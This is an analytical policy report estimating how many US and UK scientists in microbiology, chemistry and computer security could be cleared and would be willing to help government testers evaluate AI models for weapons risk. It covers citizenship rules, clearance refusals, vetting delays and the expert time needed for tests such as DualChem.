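Of the 486 denials, 78% cited finances, 33 (7%) cited foreign influence and 23 cited foreign preference. Since one denial can cite both foreign guidelines, between 33 and 56 (7% to 12%) involved a foreign tie. Some of the foreign preference cases probably began under the old passport rule, so there would likely be fewer today. The DCSA slides from 2021 list five reasons for refusing or removing contractors' clearances, none of which is foreign ties.

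Foreign influence caused 46% of the long delays in the table, more than twice as many as finances. Another 717 cases were delayed by several issues at once, which ODNI does not break down. The CIA, which refused the largest share of applicants, gave no causes for its 776 slow cases. ODNI found that foreign influence was again the most common single cause of long delays in fiscal 2016 and 2017.

Judging by these counts, foreign ties appear to delay many more applicants than they exclude. This may be because investigators can look up an American's debts in a database within minutes, but may struggle to learn what a cousin in Shenzhen does for a living. The comparison is weak, though, because defense contractors and intelligence officers are different groups, and the agencies with the longest delays may also refuse more people over foreign ties than the Defense Department does.

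The 7% is also a share of refusals, not the risk that a person with foreign ties will be refused. As an invented example, suppose an agency refuses 70 applicants over foreign ties. If 20,000 applicants have close relatives abroad, 0.35% of that group are refused over those ties. If only 1,000 do, the figure is 7%. Nobody has published the number of applicants with relatives abroad, so the real risk could be at either end of that range.

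Published decisions show that applicants with ties to a high-risk country can succeed. In one case the Department of Defense (2017) questioned an applicant's ties to Afghanistan under the foreign influence guideline, but the judge granted eligibility for access to sensitive information. This was not a security clearance, and nothing indicates that the applicant was a scientist. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals posts its industrial clearance decisions individually without totals, so finding out how scientists fare would require reading through them and picking out the scientists.

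### Security and lost expertise

The security argument for the foreign influence guideline applies even to loyal immigrants, because a hostile government can threaten a scientist's parents if they live within its reach. That risk is much smaller for a scientist whose whole family lives in the US. Wrongly clearing someone can also do more harm than wrongly refusing them. An agency that refuses a good chemist can usually find another, but it cannot take back the information if a cleared chemist reveals which step was holding up a weapons program.

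Family ties have played a part in real cases. Chi Mak, a naturalized US citizen born in China, was an engineer for a US Navy contractor. He was found guilty in 2007 of conspiring to send technical data to China, after the FBI arrested his brother at the airport with the data on a disk. But a rule about foreign relatives would not have caught Robert Hanssen, one of the most damaging spies in American history, who was an FBI agent born in Chicago and sold secrets to Moscow for money.

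The argument against applying the guideline strictly is that foreign ties and useful knowledge often come together. A chemist who trained in Moscow may be able to read old Soviet papers on nerve agents and judge whether an AI model has understood them. Her former professors and classmates are part of what makes her useful, but an adjudicator would also ask about them. ODNI noted in its fiscal 2015 report that people with rare or critical skills often have significant foreign associations that take extra time to investigate. Its example was language ability, but the same is true of laboratory experience.

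Refusal counts may also understate the loss, because they leave out people who never enter vetting. A sponsor that needs someone by the spring may choose a candidate with no relatives abroad, and a scientist who expects two years of questions about her family may turn down the offer.

Even if agencies refused one in ten naturalized citizens because of foreign ties, they would exclude roughly 2% of microbiologists, 3% of chemists and 5% of computer scientists among US citizens with doctorates in those fields. The assumed refusal rate is probably far too high, given the Defense Department's figures.

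## How much do waiting and unwillingness reduce the pool?

Employees of US contractors wait six to eight months on average for a new clearance. Experts still being vetted can join the pool later, but those who refuse to apply stay out as long as they object. Government reports on vetting don't include the number who refuse.

### Clearable experts and available experts

Far fewer experts are available in a given month than could be cleared, because they must already hold a clearance at the right level and be free to do the work.

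Slow vetting also leaves posts empty in ordinary times. If an employer starts vetting a replacement only when someone leaves, the average number of empty posts is the number of departures per month multiplied by the wait in months. Suppose a testing team of 30 loses six people a year, or one every two months. An eight-month wait would leave four posts empty on average, and a three-month wait would leave 1.5 empty.

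In September 2026, about 250 people were waiting for clearances at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and is separate from the AI testing center CAISSI. Acting director Nick Andersen said the agency had already screened and hired them (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, and in June the Homeland Security Secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs. The people waiting would fill about two-fifths of those jobs, but Andersen did not say how many of them were technical specialists.

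### Waiting times in the United States

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to figures that DCSA gave its industry committee and ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

Other official figures are much lower, mainly because they cover different people or leave out the slowest cases.

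| Cases measured | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases | Reported September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole government, target | Current | 40 days | 75 days |

The second row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The last two come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), published by the senior officials in charge of vetting reform. The council groups cases by risk, so its "Secret" and "Top Secret" rows also include some sensitive jobs that don't require access to classified information.

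DCSA switched from measuring the fastest 90% of cases to measuring all of them, so the rise from 227 to 243 days does not show that vetting got slower. According to the council's report, high-risk investigations, the group that includes Top Secret, averaged 67 days on the old measure and 82 on the new one between April and June 2026.

The contractor rows are the better guide for an outside expert a company hires to test AI models. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits. An 18-year-old recruit usually has fewer past addresses, employers and foreign contacts to check than a 45-year-old virologist.

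The older figures are also unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the waiting times it checked for spring 2024 were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method did not follow ODNI's guidance. Much of the data Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onward, so the correction should apply to the waiting times in the table.

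The number of pending cases has been growing again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report for the same quarter puts the figure at 121,000, and neither document explains the difference. Both describe growing demand, which the council expects to slow investigations.

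Many people can start a job after a preliminary decision, before vetting ends. Agencies reach that decision in about 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 days for high-risk ones. The council estimates that about 80% of workers do not have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of the agencies supplied data for the estimate. A preliminary decision is not a clearance, but a chemist could write questions from published papers while vetting continues.

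Agencies can grant some applicants an interim clearance after early checks, which is the main exception to the long wait. Applicants with complicated foreign ties are probably less likely to get one.

### AI in background checks

DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An agency official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then passing the results to a human. The article appeared in June, but the averages DCSA reported in September were still in months, so the savings probably apply to single steps rather than whole cases.

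Speeding up the investigation alone would not be enough. If AI cut a Top Secret investigation from 97 days to zero, starting and adjudicating the case would still take 146 days. If adjudication also became instant, starting the case would still use up 20 days of a 30-day test.

A government service called eVetting already adjudicates simpler cases without manual review. The council reports that 39 agencies use it, out of a target of 68. A scientist with close relatives in a high-risk country is unlikely to count as a simple case.

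### Waiting times in Britain

UK Security Vetting (UKSV) aims to finish 85% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. In April 2022 it met that deadline in 7% of cases, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Requests for DV had risen by 57% in the year to March 2022 as hiring recovered from the pandemic, while UKSV was short of staff and relied on an old computer system that often failed.

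By November 2022 the share of cases finished on time had risen to 54%, and the average wait for new DV cases had fallen from 177 days in April to 98. Part of this improvement came from putting new cases ahead of renewals, whose average wait rose from 190 days to 255. UKSV also postponed most renewals by a year, so some people with DV went longer without a review. In the 2022–23 financial year, 30% of DV cases took more than 180 days, compared with less than 4% in 2019–20.

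Security Check (SC) cases were late too. UKSV's target for them is 25 days, and 72% took longer in 2022–23.

The government says the service has since recovered. On November 27, 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told an MP that UKSV was stable and meeting all its targets, according to the copy of his written answer in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). But Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) shows that nine days earlier, Jarvis gave no figures when an MP asked what share of DV cases had finished within 95 days in each of the past six months.

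Without those figures, meeting the targets is weak evidence of speed, because UKSV can change them. In April 2022 it replaced the 95-day target for renewals with a 200-day one. If the target for new DV cases is still 85% within 95 days, UKSV could meet it while up to 15% of applicants waited longer. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* also reports a recent improvement but says that DV can take more than six months.

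In April 2026 Jarvis said that publishing detailed performance data could harm national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The Australian government's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), does publish such data, and reports 53 days for its Negative Vetting 1 clearance in the year to June 2026, against a target of 70 days. This clearance, much like SC in Britain, gives access to secret material.

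Government departments can ask UKSV to speed up to 3% of their requests. AISI might be able to use this for a few experts, but probably not for a whole team.

### A worked example of a 30-day test

Suppose an AI developer gives the US government 30 days with an unreleased model, the longest period Executive Order 14409 allows. The testers need ten cleared computer security experts, and vetting takes six months.

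Someone who applies on the first day of the test will get a decision about five months after it ends. Without interim clearances, the testers can use only people who were cleared before the test began. Doubling the number of experts who could be cleared would not add anyone in time, and neither would cutting the wait to three months, because decisions would still come two months after the test ended.

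To have ten people ready, the government would have to start vetting them at least six months ahead. If a tenth drop out, it needs to start with 12 people (10 ÷ 0.9 = 11.1, rounded up). But 12 is enough only on average. The table shows the chance that at least ten finish if each person has an independent one-in-ten chance of dropping out.

| People who start vetting | Average number who finish | Chance that at least ten finish |
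|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 11 | 9.9 | 70% |
| 12 | 10.8 | 89% |
| 13 | 11.7 | 97% |
| 14 | 12.6 | 99% |

A dropout rate of one in ten is a plausible assumption. The National Audit Office found that a growing number of people were leaving the DV process in 2022–23 because they had found other jobs, and about 16% of the contractor cases on DCSA's 2021 slides ended in neither approval nor refusal.

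Late decisions matter more than dropouts. If 30% of cases take longer than six months, as they did for DV in 2022–23, and a tenth of applicants drop out, only 63% of those who start will be cleared within six months. The government would then need to start with 16 people to have ten cleared by then, on average. Six months' notice would be too short for many applicants for an American Top Secret clearance, which takes about eight months on average.

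The government is unlikely to know eight months ahead which model it will test or which skills the test will need, so in practice it needs a standing group of cleared experts. Experts who are already cleared can move quickly, since the Defense Department takes about two days to accept the existing vetting of someone moving within the department. But ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from the government's automatic checks on cleared people can delay a move to a new contract.

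### Experts without a sponsor

A company that wants to sponsor an expert needs a facility clearance, the government's approval to handle classified work. Small firms can get stuck because they may need to see classified requirements to win a contract but need a contract to justify the clearance.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, described a plan to break this circle. The unit would give selected startups a low-cost prototype contract and sponsor their facility clearances for more than a year (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said the agency was already clearing such companies five to six times faster by checking people and buildings at the same time and using AI to sort cases. He did not say how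 long clearance took before, so the new wait is unknown.

This could help a small company that tests AI models for hacking ability, if the unit picks the company's field. It would do less for a university virologist who advises several AI companies for a few days a year, because each may have too little classified work to justify sponsoring her.

### Experts who never apply

The Performance Accountability Council says that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on working for the government because of vetting, but it does not say how many. Starting in December 2027, DCSA plans to survey people who go through background investigations. The survey will miss anyone who decided not to apply, so the funnel estimate will still lack a measured value for willingness.

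Pay is probably a larger obstacle in computer security than in biology, because a security researcher can often earn far more at an AI company than in government. The National Audit Office found that UKSV itself was short of 68 digital staff in 2022, and that it mainly blamed the terms it could offer.

University scientists may care more about publishing, because their careers depend on it. A virologist who spends three months on classified tests may have nothing to publish from them, and she may have to submit later writing on related subjects for official review. Cleared Americans also generally have to report foreign travel and some foreign contacts, which is a nuisance for someone who attends four conferences abroad each year and has coauthors in several countries.

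Past drug use may discourage people who would pass. In the 2017 letter to Congress, far fewer contractor refusals cited drugs than money problems, and American adjudicators consider how long ago the conduct happened. The Institute for Government says British assessors have no fixed criteria for passing or failing and consider how open the applicant has been. A chemist who used cannabis as a student and admits it might be cleared, but if she assumes she would fail and doesn't apply, the refusal figures won't include her.

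DV interviews put some people off because they ask about relationships, drug use and finances. Critics have argued that DV harms diversity in British intelligence work, partly because people do not understand what it involves. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that most vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged". UKSV has since published videos to explain the process, though their effect on applications is unclear.

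Willingness also depends on what the sponsor offers. Someone who would turn down a full-time government job might accept ten paid days a year, particularly if she could keep her university post and publish her other work. But a scientist asked to help with a single 30-day test would have to fill in the same long questionnaire and wait the same eight months as someone starting a career at a weapons laboratory, so short-term experts may be the most likely to refuse.

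## How many experts remain in virology, chemistry and computer security?

Up to 14,450 microbiologists, 59,550 chemists and 20,900 computer scientists with American doctorates pass the citizenship rule, and vetting would probably remove fewer than one in ten. These totals cover whole fields and include people who left the laboratory decades ago. Far fewer could judge an AI model's advice on weapons and would agree to do so. In microbiology the number could be from 14 to more than 200, depending on what share are able and what share are willing, which no survey seems to measure.

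### Whole fields after citizenship and vetting

The calculation starts from NCSES's 2023 survey counts of employed doctorate holders. The last column uses two refusal rates as bounds, 0% and the 8.5% that the CIA reported for fiscal 2015.

| Field of doctorate | Employed in the US | Citizens | Left after refusals of 8.5% or 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 15,600 | 14,450 | 13,200–14,450 |
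| Chemistry except biochemistry | 69,150 | 59,550 | 54,500–59,550 |
| Computer science | 31,050 | 20,900 | 19,100–20,900 |
| Nuclear engineering | 3,400 | 2,950 | 2,700–2,950 |

The true refusal rate is probably closer to the Defense Department's 1% to 2% than to the CIA's figure. It could be higher for scientists whom no employer has screened, but even a 17% rate would leave about 12,000 microbiologists.

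The closest available data on vetting people who handle pathogens comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Anyone who wants access to them must pass an FBI records check. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or about 0.4%. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for serious crimes and three used illegal drugs. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

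The check is much narrower than a clearance investigation because it is only an electronic search for a short list of legal bars and does not weigh debts or relatives abroad. But its results suggest that crime and drug use would exclude few of the scientists who work with pathogens.

### Adding skill and willingness

Testers also need the right knowledge and must be willing to do the work. If 1% of the 14,450 citizen microbiologists have the relevant skill and 10% of those would take part, about 14 people remain. If the shares are 5% and 30%, about 217 remain. All four percentages are assumptions, and the true values could fall outside these ranges.

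| Share of citizen microbiologists with the skill | 10% willing | 20% willing | 30% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 145 people) | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| 2% (about 290 people) | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| 5% (about 720 people) | 72 | 145 | 217 |

These figures assume that no one is refused clearance. A refusal rate of 8.5% would lower the smallest number from 14 to 13 and the largest from 217 to 198. Dropping the citizenship rule instead would raise them to 16 and 234. But raising the skill share from 1% to 5% would make every number in the table five times as large.

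Citizenship matters more in computer science, where the same assumptions give 21 to 314 citizens. Without the citizenship rule the range would be 31 to 466, so the rule cuts both estimates by about a third. The high estimate is still about 15 times the low one because the two use different assumptions about skill and willingness. The equivalent ranges are 60 to 893 for chemists and 3 to 44 for nuclear engineers.

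### Evidence on the share with the right skill

A doctorate in a relevant field is weak evidence that someone could assess an AI model for weapons risk. In the pathogen exam described earlier, the typical biologist did badly even on questions matched to their specialty.

One lenient test of skill is whether someone currently works mainly in research. The survey asked doctorate holders which activity took up most of their working hours, and NCSES reports how many named research and development. The last column below estimates how many of that group are citizens, using each field's overall citizen share.

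| Field of doctorate | Employed | Mainly research and development | Citizens among them (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 15,600 | 7,050 (45%) | 6,500 |
| Chemistry except biochemistry | 69,150 | 28,900 (42%) | 24,900 |
| Computer science | 31,050 | 10,850 (35%) | 7,300 |
| Nuclear engineering | 3,400 | 1,400 (41%) | 1,200 |

This test would remove about 8,000 citizen microbiologists, while the citizenship rule excludes 1,150 people. In computer science it would remove about 13,600 citizens, compared with 10,150 non-citizens excluded by the citizenship rule. The test is crude because a professor who mainly teaches may still know how to grow a virus, and a full-time researcher may study soil bacteria. The citizen estimates are probably a little high, since researchers tend to be younger than the rest of their field.

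Many people with a doctorate have also left science. Of the 15,600 microbiologists, 10,650 work in science occupations, according to NCSES. Another 2,700 have related jobs, such as health care or managing scientists, and 2,200 work outside science and engineering.

#### Virology

The earlier estimate, based on new doctorates, was 1,900 to 2,400 virologists who are US citizens. Membership of the American Society for Virology provides a rough check. The society represents more than 2,700 virologists internationally, according to the University of Minnesota School of Dentistry's *Mansky named President-Elect of the American Society for Virology*. That number is similar, but it includes members abroad, may include students, and leaves out American virologists who have not joined.

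A skill share of 1% of citizen microbiologists would equal about one virologist in 15, and a share of 5% would equal about one in three. The 5% share looks generous if only virologists count, because the society covers viruses of plants and bacteria as well as those of people and animals. A specialist in viruses that infect bacteria may not be able to judge a plan involving a human disease. But some of the relevant experts are bacteriologists, and a count of virologists leaves them out.

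The register of people approved to work with dangerous pathogens is more closely tied to the task. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 people with approved access at 230 registered organizations. That equals 62% of the number of citizen microbiologists, but it does not mean that 62% of them have the relevant skills. Everyone with access needs approval, so the register probably includes technicians, students and animal-care staff. It also covers people who work with toxins and with diseases of livestock and crops. The program does not publish approvals by degree or job, and some people on the register are probably not citizens.

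The number of organizations is a better guide. Of the 230 organizations, 119 are registered for "Tier 1" agents, the ones with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. If 1% to 5% of citizen microbiologists have the necessary skills, there are between one and six for each of these 119 organizations. That seems plausible for the senior scientists who design experiments and notice when they go wrong. Ten at each would make 1,190, or about 8% of citizen microbiologists, so the true share could be higher than 5%.

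Experience with the most dangerous viruses is concentrated in the eight registered organizations that have laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Five of the eight belong to the federal government. Federal laboratories of all kinds make up 13% of registered organizations but have 30% of the access approvals, or roughly 90 people each, compared with about 15 at each state or local government laboratory. This federal concentration may help with clearances, because a federal scientist already works for an agency that could sponsor one.

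#### Chemistry

The survey does not separately count chemists who have worked on chemical weapons or defenses against them, so the 1% to 5% range has less support in chemistry than in microbiology. Organic chemists, who make complex molecules, are the closest group it counts. About 15,850 of them are citizens, or 27% of citizen chemists, but most probably work on medicines, materials or other ordinary products.

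The chemistry row also leaves out 12,200 citizens in pharmacology and toxicology, which NCSES counts under biology. A toxicologist may be the right person to judge a model's claim about a poison's effect on the body, while an organic chemist would be better at judging whether a recipe for making it would work.

Applying the same percentage to every field can mislead, because a bigger field does not necessarily contain more weapons specialists. If the US had as many suitable chemists as suitable microbiologists (145 to 720), only 0.2% to 1.2% of chemists would have the right skills. With the same willingness rates, the chemistry pool would be 14 to 217 people, about a quarter of the earlier estimate of 60 to 893.

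#### Computer security

The skill share for computer security is close to a guess. Most computer scientists work on other things, many of the best security researchers have no doctorate, and these two problems don't cancel out in any predictable way. The range of 21 to 314 is therefore an estimate only for people with computer science doctorates. The number of clearable people who can break into computer systems is probably much larger.

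### Government employment as a clue to willingness

No survey measures how many scientists would do classified work for ten days a year. Government employment is a rough proxy, and NCSES reports it by field. Governments employ 2,150 of the microbiologists (14%), 4,800 of the chemists (7%) and 650 of the computer scientists (2%). The computer science figure has a standard error of 150, so the true number is probably between about 350 and 950.

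If only these people were willing to take part, and 1% to 5% of them had the skill, the pool would be 22 to 108 microbiologists, 48 to 240 chemists and 7 to 33 computer scientists. Pay may partly explain why computer science has the smallest pool even though the field has more citizens than microbiology.

The 10% to 30% range for willingness could be too high, because this substitute includes employees of state, local and foreign governments, some of whom would refuse to work on secrets. It could also be too low, because the substitute leaves out staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories, who work for contractors, and anyone who would accept only a few days of work a year.

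### Steps that depend on one another

Each share in the funnel has to be a share of the people left after the previous step. The citizen and skill shares may not be, because the people with the most recent laboratory experience are the least likely to be citizens.

Of the 15,600 microbiologists, 2,300 finished their doctorates within the past five years, according to NCSES. Applying the field's 93% citizen share gives 2,130 citizens. But across all fields, only 65% of such recent doctorates are citizens (93,250 of 143,600). At that rate, 1,490 of the 2,300 microbiologists would be citizens, and 1,370 would remain if vetting removed 8.5%.

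That corrected number is probably too low, because microbiology has fewer non-citizens than most fields. Applying the all-fields citizenship rates in NCSES's survey to microbiologists at every career stage predicts about 2,270 non-citizens, about twice the 1,150 in the survey. Halving the non-citizen rate for recent graduates to match gives about 410 non-citizens and 1,890 citizens.

The same correction in the other two fields gives very different results.

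| Field, doctorates from the past five years | People | Citizens at the field-wide share | Citizens at 65% | Citizens after matching to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 2,300 | 2,130 | 1,490 | 1,890 |
| Chemistry except biochemistry | 9,700 | 8,350 | 6,300 | 6,190 |
| Computer science | 5,900 | 3,970 | 3,830 | 1,950 |

The last column is approximate because it assumes that each field differs from the average by the same proportion at every career stage. By these estimates, the simple formula, which ignores the link, overstates the number of citizens available for tests that need recent graduates by 13% in microbiology, 35% in chemistry and 100% in computer science, where only about a third of recent graduates would be eligible.

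For a test that depends on older knowledge, the error goes the other way, since nearly all of the oldest doctorate holders are citizens.

The possible link between skill and willingness could distort the answer even more. In a hypothetical case, 400 of the 14,450 citizen microbiologists work at government defense laboratories. Half of the 400 have the skill and half are willing, which gives 100 people with both. Among the other 14,050, 1% have the skill and 10% are willing, which adds 14 and brings the true pool to 114. Multiplying the averages for the whole field, 2.4% skilled and 11% willing, would give an estimate of only 38.

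### Errors in the starting headcount

The number of experts depends on whether a survey counts people by their degree or by the job they do now. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status* counts them by job.

| Starting group | Employed | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| People with a chemistry doctorate | 69,150 | 59,550 |
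| Chemists and college chemistry teachers, whatever their doctorate | 38,100 | 32,800 |
| People with a computer science doctorate | 31,050 | 20,900 |
| Computer and information scientists and college computer science teachers, whatever their doctorate | 76,900 | 53,750 |

Counting people by job instead of by doctoral field reduces the number of chemists who are citizens by 45%, because many people with chemistry doctorates have moved into management, engineering or other work. It also makes the computing group more than two and a half times as large. At least 50,900 of the 76,900 people in computing jobs have a doctorate in a subject other than computer science, such as physics or mathematics.

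The job count is probably the better base for chemistry if the task requires current practice. Neither count is good for computer security. A physicist who writes trading software appears in the job count but may know nothing about attacks, and a self-taught researcher who finds flaws for a living appears in neither. Microbiology has no separate job count, because NCSES groups those jobs under broader headings such as "biological scientists" and "medical scientists".

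Adding immunologists, biochemists and cell and molecular biologists to the microbiologists would raise the number of citizens from 14,450 to 73,900, but the pool of experts would grow only if the new fields contain suitable people whom the original row missed. They do include some virologists. If the wider group contained the same 145 suitable people, the skill share would fall from 1% to 0.2% and the pool would stay the same. A direct count of suitable people would avoid the need to choose which fields to include.

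The survey base also leaves out several groups of people who could be eligible.

- Americans living abroad. US-trained doctorate holders outside the country number 1,750 in microbiology, 8,550 in chemistry and 5,150 in computer science, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate, residence location*. That count does not show their citizenship. If one in five were American, they would add 2% to 5% to the number of citizens.
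- People with foreign doctorates. The earlier estimate was that they would add about 5% to the number of citizens across all fields.
- Retired scientists. They would add about a sixth in microbiology and chemistry.
- People without a job. NCSES counts about 300 unemployed microbiologists and 350 who are not looking for work. They make little difference to the total, although they may have more time than most.
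- People without a doctorate. A technician who has grown cells for twenty years may spot an error in a laboratory protocol that a professor would miss. This group matters most in computer security. If there were five suitable people without a doctorate for each one with a doctorate (an invented ratio), the real pool would be six times the estimate.

### Which steps add the most uncertainty

The citizenship rule excludes a third of computer scientists but adds little uncertainty, because the survey estimates that share to within about three percentage points either way. The willingness step adds much more uncertainty, because the share who are willing could be almost anything.

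The table ranks the steps by dividing the largest pool that each one produces by the smallest, while everything else stays the same.

| Step | Values compared | Largest pool ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant skill | 1% and 5% | 5.0 |
| Willingness | 10% and 30% | 3.0 |
| Link between skill and willingness | The invented case above, 38 and 114 | 3.0 |
| Starting group, computing | Degree and job | 2.6 |
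| Link between citizenship and recent training, computer science | 1,950 and 3,970 | 2.0 |
| Starting group, chemistry | Degree and job | 1.8 |
| Refusals | 8.5% and 0% | 1.09 |
| Citizen share, computer science | 64% and 70% | 1.09 |
| Citizen share, microbiology | 90% and 95% | 1.06 |

The ranking depends partly on the values chosen, since a skill range of 2% to 4% would score 2.0. But reasonable changes to those values would not close the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For refusals to matter as much as the skill share, the range of possible refusal rates would have to run from 0% to 80% of applicants.

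The table omits people without doctorates because there is no figure for them. In computer security, they might be the most important group.

A fairly small survey could narrow the biggest gap. If a random sample of 1,000 citizen microbiologists included 30 with the relevant skill, the true share would probably be between 2% and 4%, and the ratio in the first row would fall from five to about two. Defining the skill would be the hard part, because the people who know which abilities matter most may not be able to describe them in an unclassified questionnaire.

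### How far the British figures go

The table below starts with published British figures for university academics by nationality, but its next two steps rest on assumptions. The residence column uses the earlier assumption that 80% of UK nationals have lived in the country for the past ten years. The refusal column uses the American bounds because the British government keeps its own refusal rates secret. The result applies to a reserved post that requires Developed Vetting under the ten-year rule.

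| Field | Academics, December 2022 | UK nationals | With ten years' residence (assumed) | Left after refusals of 8.5% or 0% (borrowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosciences | 13,315 | 8,530 | 6,800 | 6,200–6,800 |
| Chemistry | 3,770 | 2,340 | 1,900 | 1,700–1,900 |
| Computing | 8,580 | 4,495 | 3,600 | 3,300–3,600 |

The American skill and willingness ranges would give 7 to 102 bioscientists, 2 to 28 chemists and 4 to 54 computing academics for the reserved post. These numbers have little value even as rough estimates, because British academics include people without doctorates and "biosciences" covers everything from ecology to genetics. The same 1% would therefore describe a different group from the American one.

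The calculation can't go further because many of the most suitable British experts probably don't work at universities. If Porton Down had 100 suitable and willing scientists (an invented number), they alone would double the high estimate for biosciences.

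## Is the remaining pool large enough, and what would enlarge it?

The pool is probably large enough for the tests that the American and British governments now run, unless a test needs cleared experts within weeks. A lack of money will probably limit CAISI, the main US testing center, before a shortage of eligible scientists does. Making permanent residents eligible would add 35% to the number of eligible computer scientists but only 5% to the number of microbiologists.

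### How much expert time a test takes

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no count of the experts who wrote and reviewed them.

DualChem, a newer chemistry test, has 600 questions. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, released it in October 2026 under an agreement with CAISSI. Each question could serve ordinary research or someone planning harm. According to *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions and PhD-level experts reviewed them. Government specialists helped decide the test's scope and question categories. The paper gives no headcount either.

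We can still roughly estimate demand from the number of questions. We assume that each question takes one working day of expert time (five hours to write and revise it, and an hour and a half for each of two reviewers) and that each expert gives ten days a year. The last column of the table below repeats the earlier estimates of how many citizens with doctorates have the skill and would take part.

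| Test | Questions | Expert days | Experts needed for one year | Estimated US pool in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 279 | 279 | 28 | 14–217 |
| DualChem | 600 | 600 | 60 | 60–893 |

If the high estimates are right, the virology test would take up 13% of the pool for a year and the chemistry test, DualChem, 7%. If the low ones are right, 14 microbiologists would need two years to write the virology test, and the chemistry test would occupy every suitable chemist for a year. Doubling the time per question would double the expert time needed in each case.

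Neither test required a clearance, so the real demand for cleared people is much smaller. DualChem's division of labor could also work for secret material, with government specialists choosing the topics and a larger uncleared group writing most of the questions. If cleared chemists had to write only a tenth of a 600-question test, six of them could each finish their share in ten days.

The demand for experts does recur. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions and not the underlying skill. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale therefore kept DualChem's questions private. Even a private test becomes less useful as models improve. The models Scale tested averaged about 50% on DualChem, and the best reached about 67%.

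AI can't yet replace the experts who decide which questions are dangerous. When Scale asked models to rate the severity of chemistry scenarios, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. Other parts of the work need less expertise. Trials of how much a language model helps non-specialists, for example, can recruit from a far larger pool. In one such trial by Scale, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their scores on dual-use tasks from about 32% to about 48% when they had a model to help.

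DualChem took 20 months from the agreement in February 2025 to its release. A chemist who applied for a Top Secret clearance at the start would typically have received it in under 10 months, so vetting need not delay a project planned this far ahead.

Testing models as they come out takes a permanent team as well as question writers. The AI Security Institute does not seem to publish the size of its chemical and biological team, which would be the most useful figure for estimating British demand for experts.

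### What CAISSI can afford

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a budget of roughly $80 million for AISI.

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that does similar technical work, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. That gives a rough cost of $186,000 per employee, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 54 people, or nine for each of the six teams on its website, and AISI's would pay for about 430.

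Salaries in the AI industry make this worse. According to the same proposal, new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. Biologists and chemists may be cheaper to hire, because fewer of them have offers from AI companies.

None of CAISI's six teams, including the chemical and biological team and the cyber team, was hiring on September 30, 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The center requires its employees to be US citizens, even for unclassified work. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. His predecessor lasted only days, ABC News reports. NIST, the center's parent agency, has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop.

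### Which limit binds first

The limit on unclassified tests is money. A company or agency can use both citizens and non-citizens, subject to export controls and its own hiring rules. DualChem shows that a contractor can find enough chemists to write 600 questions.

Vetting time is the first limit when a classified test arrives at short notice, because only people who already hold a clearance can help. One of the center's job notices, from when it was still called CAISI, shows how narrow that group can be. The job was to map AI models' hacking abilities to real attacks. According to NIST, applicants needed a current Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material because the duties required that access immediately. They also needed at least a year of advanced work on attacks and a degree with specified courses in computing or mathematics.

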